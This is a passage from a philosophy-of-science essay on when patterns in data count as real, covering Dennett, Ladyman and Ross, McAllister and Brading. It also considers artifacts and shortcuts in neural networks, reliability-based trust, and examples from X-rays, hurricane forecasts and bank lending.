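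Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

His other criterion is prediction, which he illustrates with the Game of Life, a simulation by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are on or off, each with eight neighbours. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns or stays on, and every other cell turns or stays off. An arrangement of five on cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps one cell down and one to the right. To find out where a glider will be after 400 steps, someone could apply the rule 400 times to every cell in the area, or move the glider 100 cells diagonally. The shortcut fails if stray cells get in the way, but it usually works and saves a great deal of calculation.

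Cells in the Game of Life don't move, but a glider appears to travel across the grid. Ladyman notes in *Patterns All The Way Up* that a glider soon has no cells in common with its earlier self, so it persists only as a structure. Philosophers have applied Dennett's idea of real patterns to chemical bonds, languages and the tree of life.

Several real patterns can exist in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that is wrong only 5% of the time. Both do better than chance and both get rich, so Dennett sees no need to say that one of them is mistaken. Which pattern is more useful depends on how much errors matter and how much work the calculations take.

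### Ladyman and Ross's definition

Ladyman and Don Ross thought that Dennett's criteria let in too many patterns, and made a pattern's reality depend on how much error an observer would tolerate. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, quotes the definition from their 2007 book, *Every Thing Must Go*. In plain terms, a pattern is real if it meets three requirements:

1. It is projectible, so people can use it to predict cases they have not yet observed.
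2. A model of it encodes some regularity more economically than a bit map would. Ladyman and Ross measure this by logical depth, roughly the amount of computing it takes to recover the data from the encoding.
3. No physically possible device could make the same predictions from a simpler real pattern.

The last requirement is the new one. For example, a system of circles turning on other circles can predict where the planets will appear in the sky, but Kepler's ellipses predict this more simply, so the circles would not count as a real pattern.

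McAllister objects that this requirement relies on current physics to determine which devices are possible, although physics is supposed to be one of the results of finding real patterns. He also thinks it allows at most one real pattern in each data set. That reading seems too strict, because temperature records contain both a daily and a yearly cycle, and since nobody could predict either from the other, neither makes the other unnecessary.

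### McAllister's argument

McAllister's own argument starts from simple arithmetic. Suppose the data are 2, 4, 7, 8. In each row of this table, the pattern and the remainder add up to the data:

| Pattern | Remainder |
|---|---|
| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | −3, −1, 2, 3 |
| 9, 1, 0, 3 | −7, 3, 7, 5 |

Any other four numbers would also fit, with a suitable remainder. McAllister uses "noise" to mean whatever remains after the subtraction, whether or not it involves any error.

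Scientists often study several patterns in the same data. The sea surface is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles, which oceanographers attribute to the Earth's rotation. It is about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka, because mass is unevenly distributed inside the Earth. It is about 0.2 metres higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end, partly because of tides, currents and winds. Someone studying one of these patterns would treat the others as part of the noise.

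From this starting point, McAllister argues as follows:

1. Patterns in data are our only evidence of structures in the world, by which he means the causes that produce the data. Any difference between structures must therefore show up as a difference between patterns.
2. Every set of data contains every pattern of the same length, with some remainder.
3. If only some of these patterns correspond to structures, people must be able to detect a difference between those patterns and the rest.
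4. A criterion for doing so must not assume that we already know which structures exist, because that is what we are trying to find out.
5. It must not depend on human choices either, such as a rule that noise must stay below 10%.
6. Neither projectibility nor compression provides such a criterion, and McAllister believes that nothing else does.
7. Every pattern therefore has an equal claim to correspond to a structure. If any pattern is real, they all are.

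McAllister argues against projectibility with an example of two patterns that each fit a set of data with 5% noise. In a new set of data, one still has 5% noise and the other has 30%. He says that the second pattern is still present in the new data, and that we have only learned that its noise is higher than we thought. Calling it unreal would require a limit on noise, which someone would have to choose. He adds that if we had a complete record of every observation anyone will ever make, the order in which people made them could not determine which patterns in the record were real.

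He objects to compression because it depends on whatever else affects the data. Suppose a heater adds 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees to a room's temperature in four successive hours, while other influences add 3, 1, −1 and −3 degrees. Every reading is then 5 degrees above the starting temperature. The shortest description is "always 5", which leaves out the rising pattern even though the heater is still causing it.

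He also gives a positive reason for treating all patterns as real. The world causes an entire data set, so some combination of causes must have produced each part of it, including the part we call noise. For example, astronomers used to disregard the marks that atmospheric ozone left in their records of starlight. In 2005, Elizabeth Griffin used these marks to study how ozone levels had changed during the twentieth century.

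### What McAllister thought in 1997

Three decades earlier, McAllister (1997) used the same arithmetic in *Phenomena and Patterns in Data Sets* to argue for a different conclusion, that investigators stipulate which patterns count as phenomena. Kepler took the phenomenon of a planet's orbit to be an ellipse, with a certain amount of noise. Newton took it to be a slightly different curve, which allows for the pull of other bodies and leaves less noise. On this view, each chose what to explain, and there was no one true pattern to find. The data on lead could likewise support a constant melting point or one that varies with some unknown factor.

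At that time McAllister rejected the idea that every pattern corresponds to a phenomenon, because there would then be infinitely many phenomena. But in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us* (2009), he accepts a conclusion of this kind, that the world contains all possible structures, and calls such a world "radically polymorphous". In 2026 he still leans towards this view but calls it a hunch. His main argument is compatible with the possibility that a single structure might produce many patterns.

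In 1997 McAllister thought that a pattern counted as a phenomenon because scientists chose to study it. He now thinks that the pattern corresponded to something in the world before anyone chose it. Scientists would behave the same way on either view, since they would still choose which patterns to study.

### Testing the premises

Being able to write data as a sum does not show that each term has its own cause. A farmer with 12 cows can write 12 as 20 − 8, but it does not follow that one thing produced 20 cows and another removed 8. Sometimes the terms do have separate causes. If someone switched off the heater, its contribution would disappear and the other influences would remain. But something caused the first set of data as a whole, and a person then divided it up. We have no reason to think that anything could be switched off to remove 9, 1, 0, 3 from it.

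McAllister answers a similar objection by saying that the pattern itself is the evidence of its cause. But the pattern 9, 1, 0, 3 would have been present, with some remainder, in any four numbers. A fact that would hold whatever the world was like cannot be evidence of what the world is like. Only the remainder depends on the data, and McAllister thinks the remainder has no bearing on whether a pattern is real.

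One of McAllister's own examples conflicts with this view. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that moving a magnet near a wire and moving the wire near the magnet produced an electric current by two different processes. Einstein noted in 1905 that the measurements were the same in both cases, and concluded that there was only one process. McAllister uses this to support his claim that a difference between structures must show up as a difference in patterns. But if every set of data contains every pattern, two equally long sets always contain the same patterns. The comparison makes sense only for patterns that fit the measurements closely, so the size of the remainder must matter.

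Failure on new data can also call for more than a revised estimate of noise. Suppose the four numbers after 2, 4, 7, 8 turn out to be 10, 12, 13, 16. The table gives the average size of the remainder, ignoring minus signs, for three patterns. The last is a cubic curve that passes exactly through the first four numbers and then predicts 4, −8, −31 and −68.

| Pattern | First four numbers | Next four numbers |
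|---|---|---|
| Counting up in twos | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 5 | 2.25 | 7.75 |
| Cubic curve | 0 | 38.5 |

McAllister could say that the cubic is still present and its noise has risen from 0 to 38.5. But someone who proposed the cubic as the rule behind the data would have predicted the next points incorrectly. The cubic fitted perfectly at first only because it has four adjustable numbers, enough to pass through any four points.

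We can see this without agreeing on a limit for noise, because Dennett asks only whether a pattern predicts better than guessing. If guessing means repeating the average of the first four numbers, 5.25, then "always 5" does slightly worse than guessing and the cubic does far worse. People still have to decide what counts as guessing, so Dennett's criterion depends partly on human choice. Someone who had the complete record of observations could fit a pattern to one half and check it against the other, regardless of which observations people had made first.

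McAllister's argument against compression is stronger. It shows that the shortest description of some data can miss a cause that other causes hide, but he would also need to show that a short description can pick out a pattern with no cause, and he doesn't. The balance between the heater and the other influences causes the steady temperature in the heated room, and people can safely bet on 5 for as long as that balance lasts. Dennett also doesn't require the shortest description, only one shorter than the bit map, so several patterns can count as real at once.

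Another way to resist the argument is to deny that phenomena are patterns in data. Apel (2011) rejects McAllister's reading of Bogen and Woodward on this point. The melting point is a property of the lead, and the average of the readings is only evidence for it.

### Robustness and triangulation

In *Autonomous patterns and scientific realism*, Brading accepts that every pattern fits the data with some remainder, but considers this trivial. She thinks it is significant that some patterns are robust. Researchers can reproduce a robust pattern by repeating a procedure and can also reach it by different procedures. She argues that scientific realists, who think that successful theories describe the world as it is, are entitled to count only robust patterns as phenomena.

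She compares this with Newton's first law, which says that a body moves in a straight line at constant speed unless a force acts on it. Someone could choose any body, such as a wooden horse on a merry-go-round, declare that no force acts on it, and invent forces to explain how everything else moves relative to the horse. This is always possible, so we learn nothing about the world from it. But physicists found standards of motion that let them explain the movements of bodies by simple forces between them, and the world could have been one where this was impossible.

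Brading admits that this reasoning is partly circular, because researchers use existing theory to judge which patterns are robust. She thinks McAllister would have to show that the circularity is harmful. She also lets researchers specify how much noise they will accept, which he would count as a human choice. However, that choice only sets the limit, and whether a pattern keeps appearing within it depends on the world.

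Her defence of realism is modest. She concedes that robustness does not show that the world has a single correct description, because different patterns can be robust in different contexts and for people with different interests.

Ladyman adds that real objects usually appear in more than one kind of measurement, and often at different scales. He calls this triangulation. The last doubters accepted atoms after several unrelated methods gave matching values for Avogadro's number, the number of atoms or molecules in a standard amount of a substance. Geologists first proposed tectonic plates to explain large-scale evidence from rocks and fossils, and eventually accepted them because of magnetic measurements of the ocean floor. Ladyman considers the Game of Life misleading in this respect, because gliders appear in only one kind of data, whereas temperature, for example, appears in many.

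McAllister's 2026 chapter only briefly mentions this idea, which he calls "consilience", and cites his earlier papers for criticism of it. His 2009 paper gives a reason to reject it. He argues that if patterns are our only access to structures, we should count different patterns as evidence of different structures. No observation could show that two patterns come from one structure, and a structure that produces several patterns might as well count as several structures. Also, if one structure can produce many patterns, the simplest theory would be that a single structure produces everything. On this view, two kinds of measurement that show different patterns could never be evidence of the same thing.

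That makes the agreement about Avogadro's number hard to explain. McAllister himself mentions that physicists can calculate the number from Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid, which other researchers discard as noise. If Brownian motion and the other methods each revealed a different structure, it would be a remarkable coincidence that they all led to about the same number. McAllister could reply that this agreement is just one more pattern in the combined measurements, with no better claim to be real than any other. But then he would again be assuming that a close fit is no evidence that a pattern is real.

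Triangulation works better as evidence for a pattern than as evidence against one. A pattern that appears in only one kind of measurement may still be real if nobody has built an instrument that could detect it another way.

### A pattern that only a network has found

Suppose a network that reads X-rays relies on a pattern that nobody can name, and the pattern keeps predicting the training label on new X-rays from the same hospitals. For Dennett, the lack of a name doesn't matter. He says that creatures with different senses might easily perceive patterns that we cannot, and that these patterns would exist whether or not we noticed them.

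The network's success clearly meets Dennett's criterion of prediction, but it less clearly meets his criterion of a shorter description. The labels for 50,000 pictures in ten categories take about 166,000 bits, while a network with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million. However, Dennett requires only that a shorter description exist, and the network might be a needlessly long version of it.

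His standard also counts shortcuts as real. In the pneumonia study, clues to which hospital had taken an X-ray predicted the label better than chance, so they formed a real pattern in that collection. Bogen and Woodward would be stricter. In a 1997 paper, McAllister quotes Woodward as saying that a phenomenon must not be just an artifact of the detection technique or the local environment. The hospital clues would fail this condition, and an unnamed pattern might too.

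Ladyman and Ross's definition would require researchers to ask whether some simpler pattern could make the same predictions. Gichoya and her colleagues tried something similar by predicting race from age, sex, disease and body build together. Their predictions were much worse than those of networks that used the X-rays. This suggests that those four clues could not replace whatever the networks used, but some other combination might.

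On McAllister's 2026 view, the unnamed pattern is real, but so is every pattern that the network ignored or that failed on new X-rays. A doctor would therefore have no reason to rely on the pattern just because it is real. On his 1997 view, the pattern would become a phenomenon if researchers chose to study it. They could do so by pointing to a feature in the network, without knowing what the feature stood for.

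Brading's answer would depend on whether the pattern reappeared when researchers repeated the procedure or used a different one. Many of the parts that sparse autoencoders find would do badly on this test, since fewer than half reappeared in Paulo and Belrose's experiments when only the random starting weights changed. Ladyman would also want to see the pattern in another kind of measurement, such as a blood test. This is difficult when nobody can name the pattern, because researchers don't know what else to measure.

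## When a pattern nobody can name may be trusted

A doctor who learns that a network's unnamed pattern is real still doesn't know whether to act on it. A pattern that predicts well may be what signal processing calls an artifact, and come from the equipment instead of the patient. Researchers have argued over whether non-robust features are signal or noise, and Buckner thinks they have overlooked this possibility.

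### Artifacts

An artifact is a regularity that comes partly from the method of recording or processing. Unlike random noise, it is often useful for prediction. Buckner's simplest example is lens flare, the rings and streaks that appear when someone points a camera towards a bright light. The flare gives information about where the light is and how strong it is. But the rings aren't in the scene itself, and their appearance depends on the lens as much as on the light.

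Another example is the overshoot in a Fourier series, which approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. Take a signal that stays at −1 for half of each cycle, then jumps to 1 and stays there for the other half. Its series is

(4/π) × ( sin x + sin 3x ÷ 3 + sin 5x ÷ 5 + … )

Just after the jump, the sum rises above 1 before it settles. Adding more waves moves this peak closer to the jump but hardly lowers it:

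| Waves added up | Height of the peak | Distance from the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.19 | 1/12 of a cycle |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1/40 of a cycle |
| 100 | 1.18 | 1/400 of a cycle |

The original signal never exceeds 1, so the peak is a product of the method, but it reliably indicates that a jump is nearby. An engineer can use the peak to find when the signal jumps, but taking it as the signal's strength would give a figure 18% too high.

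Information scientists often define artifacts as unintended or unwanted features that processing introduces. Buckner points out that by this definition, the same feature can be an artifact for one purpose and not for another. The director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled his first *Star Trek* film with lens flares to suggest a dazzling future. The flares were not artifacts for his purpose, but a viewer who mistook one for a weapon firing would misunderstand the scene.

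Artifacts differ from shortcuts. The grass behind a cow is a shortcut but not an artifact, because it was in the field before anyone took a photograph. The reversed black and white in some of Mount Sinai's X-rays could be both, since the hospital's way of storing images produced it and a network could use it to guess who had pneumonia.

Buckner also warns against calling a feature an artifact just because people can't perceive it. Some birds, for example, have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes and may see strong contrasts in feathers that look uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts may help explain why a mating display works.

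### Buckner's three tests

One way to identify an artifact is to trace its cause. Networks that generate images used to leave faint checkerboard patterns in them. Researchers traced these patterns to the step size of one operation in the network and its interaction with the data, and developed a method that reduced them.

Nobody has a comparable account of non-robust features, but Goh has described two types. In an ensemble, many features that are useless on their own add up to a useful one, as the 10,000 tiny differences in brightness did in the earlier example. A containment mixes a useful robust feature with a useless non-robust one. Buckner thinks scientists could drop containments without loss, because a better feature would predict the same things, but that they might want to keep some ensembles.

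The next test, which Ladyman also recommends, is triangulation, or comparing different methods. Sociologists use it because none of their survey methods is fully trustworthy on its own. Buckner proposes training many kinds of network on the same data, because a feature they all learn is less likely to be an artifact of any one of them.

The evidence on non-robust features is mixed. Networks with different designs seem to learn them, since an adversarial example made for one design often fools another. But Li and colleagues found that these features were of little use to networks trained without labels. We would expect this if the features were artifacts of training on labels, but the experiment doesn't settle whether they are.

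Agreement between designs is also weaker evidence than it seems. Cameras with similar lenses will all produce flares, and buying more of them won't reveal the problem. Buckner sees this difficulty. Researchers who don't know which part of the training produces a feature also don't know which part to vary, so triangulation depends on some progress in finding causes.

The last test is to intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. While working in Germany, Buckner used to cycle through a forest where the flickering sunlight gave him a migraine aura, a jagged blind spot that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in the country, so an aura perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day. But stopping the aura with medicine would have changed nothing about the forest. By contrast, if biologists could use a network's unnamed pattern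 to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern was not an artifact.

Pasting a cow onto sand tests whether a model uses a pattern, whereas Buckner's test changes the thing under study. His test is more demanding than prediction requires. Removing a measles rash doesn't cure measles, but the rash isn't an artifact, and doctors are right to rely on it. Buckner accepts that some sciences may have to settle for patterns that hold up in many different situations. His test is also hard to apply to an unnamed pattern in X-rays, because researchers may be able to alter the pattern in the image without knowing what they would have to alter in the patient.

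### Trusting a reliable process

Some philosophers think people can trust a network's output without knowing which patterns it uses. Durán and Formanek, in *Grounds for trust* (2019), argue that people can gain knowledge from computer simulations that remain partly opaque. Their theory, computational reliabilism, adapts the general idea that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. For example, someone can reasonably believe a thermometer's reading without knowing how the thermometer works.

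In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning. Since nobody can observe reliability directly, he looks for indicators of it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) sorts these into technical qualities such as accuracy and robustness, the use of established scientific knowledge, and acceptance by scientific and other communities. Acceptance seems the weakest indicator, because a community can accept a method before anyone notices its shortcuts. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) adds that reliability gives only defeasible reasons to use an output, which further evidence can override.

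The theory is harder to apply when a doctor and a network disagree. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* argues against simply following whichever is more reliable, because the answer depends on how one measures reliability. Suppose the network is right for 90% of all patients and the doctor for 85%, but for patients X-rayed in bed the figures are 70% and 80%. The doctor is then the better guide for a patient in bed. Someone who knew which pattern the network used might have guessed that it would do worse on these patients. Without that knowledge, people have to find such groups by trial and error, which is difficult because each patient belongs to a great many groups.

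Doboszewski and Elder are more specific about when an opaque method deserves trust. They study the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide network of radio telescopes that published the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019. It records data faster than researchers can analyse them, which makes machine learning attractive. They propose these conditions:

- The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
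- Researchers keep track of the biases that their choices may introduce.
- Researchers test the method where they already have results from other methods.
- If they then use it in new territory, its results agree with those of independent methods.

A case from cosmology shows why the training data matter. Researchers trained a network to estimate how much matter a simulated universe contained, and its estimate from a single galaxy was within about 10%. But a network trained on either of two families of simulations failed on the other. Because the networks were opaque, nobody could easily tell which patterns learned from one family did not hold in the other.

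The last condition rules out some impressive results. An algorithm called PRIMO produced an image of the black hole in the galaxy M87 that was about twice as sharp as the original. PRIMO learned from simulations which fine details usually accompany which coarse ones, then filled in details too small for the telescopes to resolve. Doboszewski and Elder think such details may be useful as guesses about what later observations will show, but don't consider conclusions drawn from them reliable, because there is nothing independent to check the details against.

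### Prediction, understanding and discovery

A reliable network may still fail to help anyone understand what it predicts. Emily Sullivan argues that the main reason is not opacity but link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model with the phenomenon. Jensen (2026) summarises her view in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*. On this view, a machine-learning model resembles scientists' simplified toy models, and it shows only how a phenomenon could come about until researchers reduce the link uncertainty.

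On this view, reading every parameter of the pneumonia network would not help much, because the missing evidence is about lungs and hospitals. But Sullivan thinks the higher-level features the model relies on matter more than the details of its computation. If nobody can identify those features, it is hard to see how anyone could collect evidence that links them to a disease.

Beisbart, in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), asks for more. He considers a scientist who has trained a network and used it to predict some event, such as a thunderstorm. For her to understand why the event occurs, he sets five conditions:

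- She has an explanation, which is an argument that includes something like a law, a cause or a mechanism and leaves out irrelevant information.
- The explanation is correct in its central respects.
- She accepts it.
- She can reason with it, for example about what would have happened if the conditions had been slightly different.
- She has good grounds for accepting it.

His main example is a set of 32 networks that forecast the weather from only a few types of data. They did almost as well as a leading European forecasting model, although their developers had used hardly any knowledge of meteorology. One can write such a forecast as an argument: the weather is now in a certain state; later weather depends on present weather in the way the network calculates; therefore the weather will be in another state. The conclusion depends on the middle step, which isn't a known law of nature and doesn't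 describe a cause. The network may have learned something that amounts to a law, but the scientist doesn't know whether it has, so she has no explanation to accept or reason with.

A conventional weather simulation is different because programmers put the laws of fluid motion into it. In a 2023 study, a network trained on the orbits of the planets turned out to contain Newton's law of gravitation, but the researchers had built two of Newton's other laws into it. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out". He also disagrees with Sullivan about link uncertainty, arguing that a scientist could have strong evidence that a network tracks correlations in the world and still not know whether it contains an explanation.

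Beisbart accepts that networks are useful for discovery, and cites the philosopher Eamon Duede, who argues that opacity is harmless when a network only suggests a hypothesis that people then test by other means. In one of Duede's examples, from knot theory, a team suspected that a knot's geometric properties were connected with an algebraic property called its signature. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry, and it was right about 78% of the time, which suggested a connection. The mathematicians based a conjecture on the three geometric properties that most affected its predictions. They found counterexamples, revised the conjecture and proved the new version. The proof doesn't depend on the network, so nobody needs to understand the network to accept the theorem.

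Duede answers the objection that the mathematicians looked inside the network when they measured which inputs mattered. He says they could have found the same three properties, more slowly, by training networks on different combinations of inputs. His argument is convincing for mathematics, but it applies only when someone tests the network's output independently. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics because a network's output indicates pneumonia has treated that output as a finding without such a test.

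### A perfect explanation of a perfect model

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that even if researchers knew exactly which patterns a model uses, and the model never made a mistake, they still would not know how the phenomenon being modeled works.

An ordinary hall light with a switch at each end shows why. Two wires run between the switches. One wire carries current when the left switch is up and the right one is down, and the other carries current when the left switch is down and the right one is up. Here are two models that predict whether the light is on:

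- Model A checks whether either wire carries current.
- Model B counts the switches that are up and answers "on" if the count is exactly one.

Both models are right for all four combinations of switch positions. Model B counts switches, and a faithful explanation of it would include this, but the hall's wiring doesn't count anything. Someone who took the explanation as a description of the wiring would be wrong, even though the model is reliable and the explanation is faithful to it.

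Oh and Jin's argument has the same form:

1. To measure reliability, researchers compare the model's outputs with what actually happens.
2. To measure faithfulness, they compare the explanation with the model.
3. Neither comparison uses any information about how the phenomenon produces its outcomes.
4. Two models can agree with the phenomenon in every case and yet work differently inside, so that at most one of them works as the phenomenon does.
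5. Both models, with faithful explanations, would pass both tests. Passing therefore can't justify the claim that the phenomenon works as the explanation describes.

A scientist with model A would believe something true about the wiring, but only by luck, because model B would have given her equally good test results.

The key premise is the fourth, that matching behaviour does not require matching structure. The best reply draws on an argument Beisbart considers. If a network succeeded across an extremely broad range of cases, it would be hard to explain how, unless it had picked up the relevant laws or causes. Its success wouldn't prove that it had, but scientists often accept a theory because it best explains the evidence. Beisbart doesn't object to this reasoning in principle, but he thinks it doesn't suit present networks, because most have a narrow range of uses and could succeed through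 correlations alone.

A broader test could help in the hall light example. If an electrician cuts one of the wires, the light no longer comes on in one of the two positions where it used to. Model A has a separate step for each wire, so removing the matching step gives the right prediction, while Model B has no such step to remove. This would not contradict Oh and Jin, who agree that experiments on the phenomenon can supply the missing evidence but argue that it has to come from outside the two tests.

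Their argument is less convincing about what would happen if the inputs changed, which they count as part of a phenomenon's structure, along with causes and mechanisms. But both models correctly predict that flipping either switch will turn the light on or off. When people can change the inputs independently, a model that is right for every combination of them shows what changing them would do, whatever its mechanism. An equally accurate model of X-rays would not show what changing the image would do to the patient, because editing an X-ray doesn't alter the patient.

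Oh and Jin do not object to using a reliable model for prediction. They also allow that an explanation of the model can suggest hypotheses when other evidence supports those hypotheses, so their argument is compatible with most of what Durán and Duede claim.

### Hurricane forecasts

Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center rely on AI models although nobody can list the patterns those models use. According to eNCA's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the center began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that guide its staff. An August 2026 paper in *Nature* found that the model's three-day forecasts were on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. Dan Brown, who heads the center's operations, called the DeepMind model one of the best-performing aids for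 predicting a storm's path and strength.

Hurricane Isaias, which reached Florida in October 2026, was one test of DeepMind's forecasting model. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first predicted a track further west, towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model correctly predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One correct forecast could be luck, but every storm tests the model again, and the result is known within days.

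This is the kind of evidence that reliabilists ask for. It also meets most of Doboszewski and Elder's conditions, since forecasters can compare the AI models with physics-based ones. According to Brown, though, the baseline on which the AI models were trained was built with physics-based models, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks. The storm's actual path is a better check because it doesn't depend on any model.

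A good record doesn't guarantee that the next forecast will be right. The forecast could be wrong for a storm unlike any in the training data, and Brown says that individual models sometimes "wildly flip" their predictions from one run to the next. The center's specialists therefore decide which models to trust for each storm, and they check live data from aircraft and satellites, which he says an algorithm does not do. They can do this without knowing which patterns the model uses. But the forecast alone would not meet Beisbart's conditions for understanding why Isaias turned towards Florida.

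### Errors that show late or never

Many decisions provide no such feedback. Suppose a bank uses a network to choose among 1,000 loan applicants. It lends to 600 of them, and 570 repay, which is 95%. The bank can't tell from its records whether the network chose well, because it never finds out how many of the other 400 would have repaid. The network chose well if only 100 of them would have, but if 380 would have, which is also 95%, the bank could have done as well by choosing at random.

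Sometimes feedback comes too late. If a network predicts from a scan whether a patient will develop a disease within 20 years, the first complete check of its predictions takes 20 years. By then the hospital will probably have replaced its scanners, and the check will only show how well the network worked on images from the old ones.

Computational reliabilism offers little help here. The network may be reliable, but nobody has the track record that would justify believing that it is. Duede's defence does not apply either, because the bank acts on the output instead of testing it. The bank lacks the kind of evidence Sullivan describes, and knowing the pattern would help it find some. If the bank learned that the network relied on the make of phone each person applied from, it could investigate whether this has any lasting connection with repayment. People therefore need to know more about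 a pattern when they have fewer chances to see it fail.

The alternative is to create the missing feedback. The bank could lend to 40 of the rejected applicants, chosen at random. If about 38 repaid, it would know that the network's rejections included many good customers. If only about 10 did, it would know that most of the rejected applicants were bad risks, but it would have made about 30 bad loans to find out. A hospital could likewise give further tests to a random sample of the patients whom a network had classified as healthy.

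Random checks do not expose every error. Oh and Jin describe a network that detects a lung disease from how patients are positioned for the X-ray. Suppose that in every hospital where anyone can test it, sick patients are positioned one way and healthy patients another. The network would then give the same answers as one that used the disease itself, so testing more patients would not distinguish the two. One sick patient positioned like a healthy one would show which pattern the network uses, but such a patient would never turn up by chance. Researchers would have to edit an image or find a ward that positions everyone the same way, which they would do only if they already suspected that positioning mattered.
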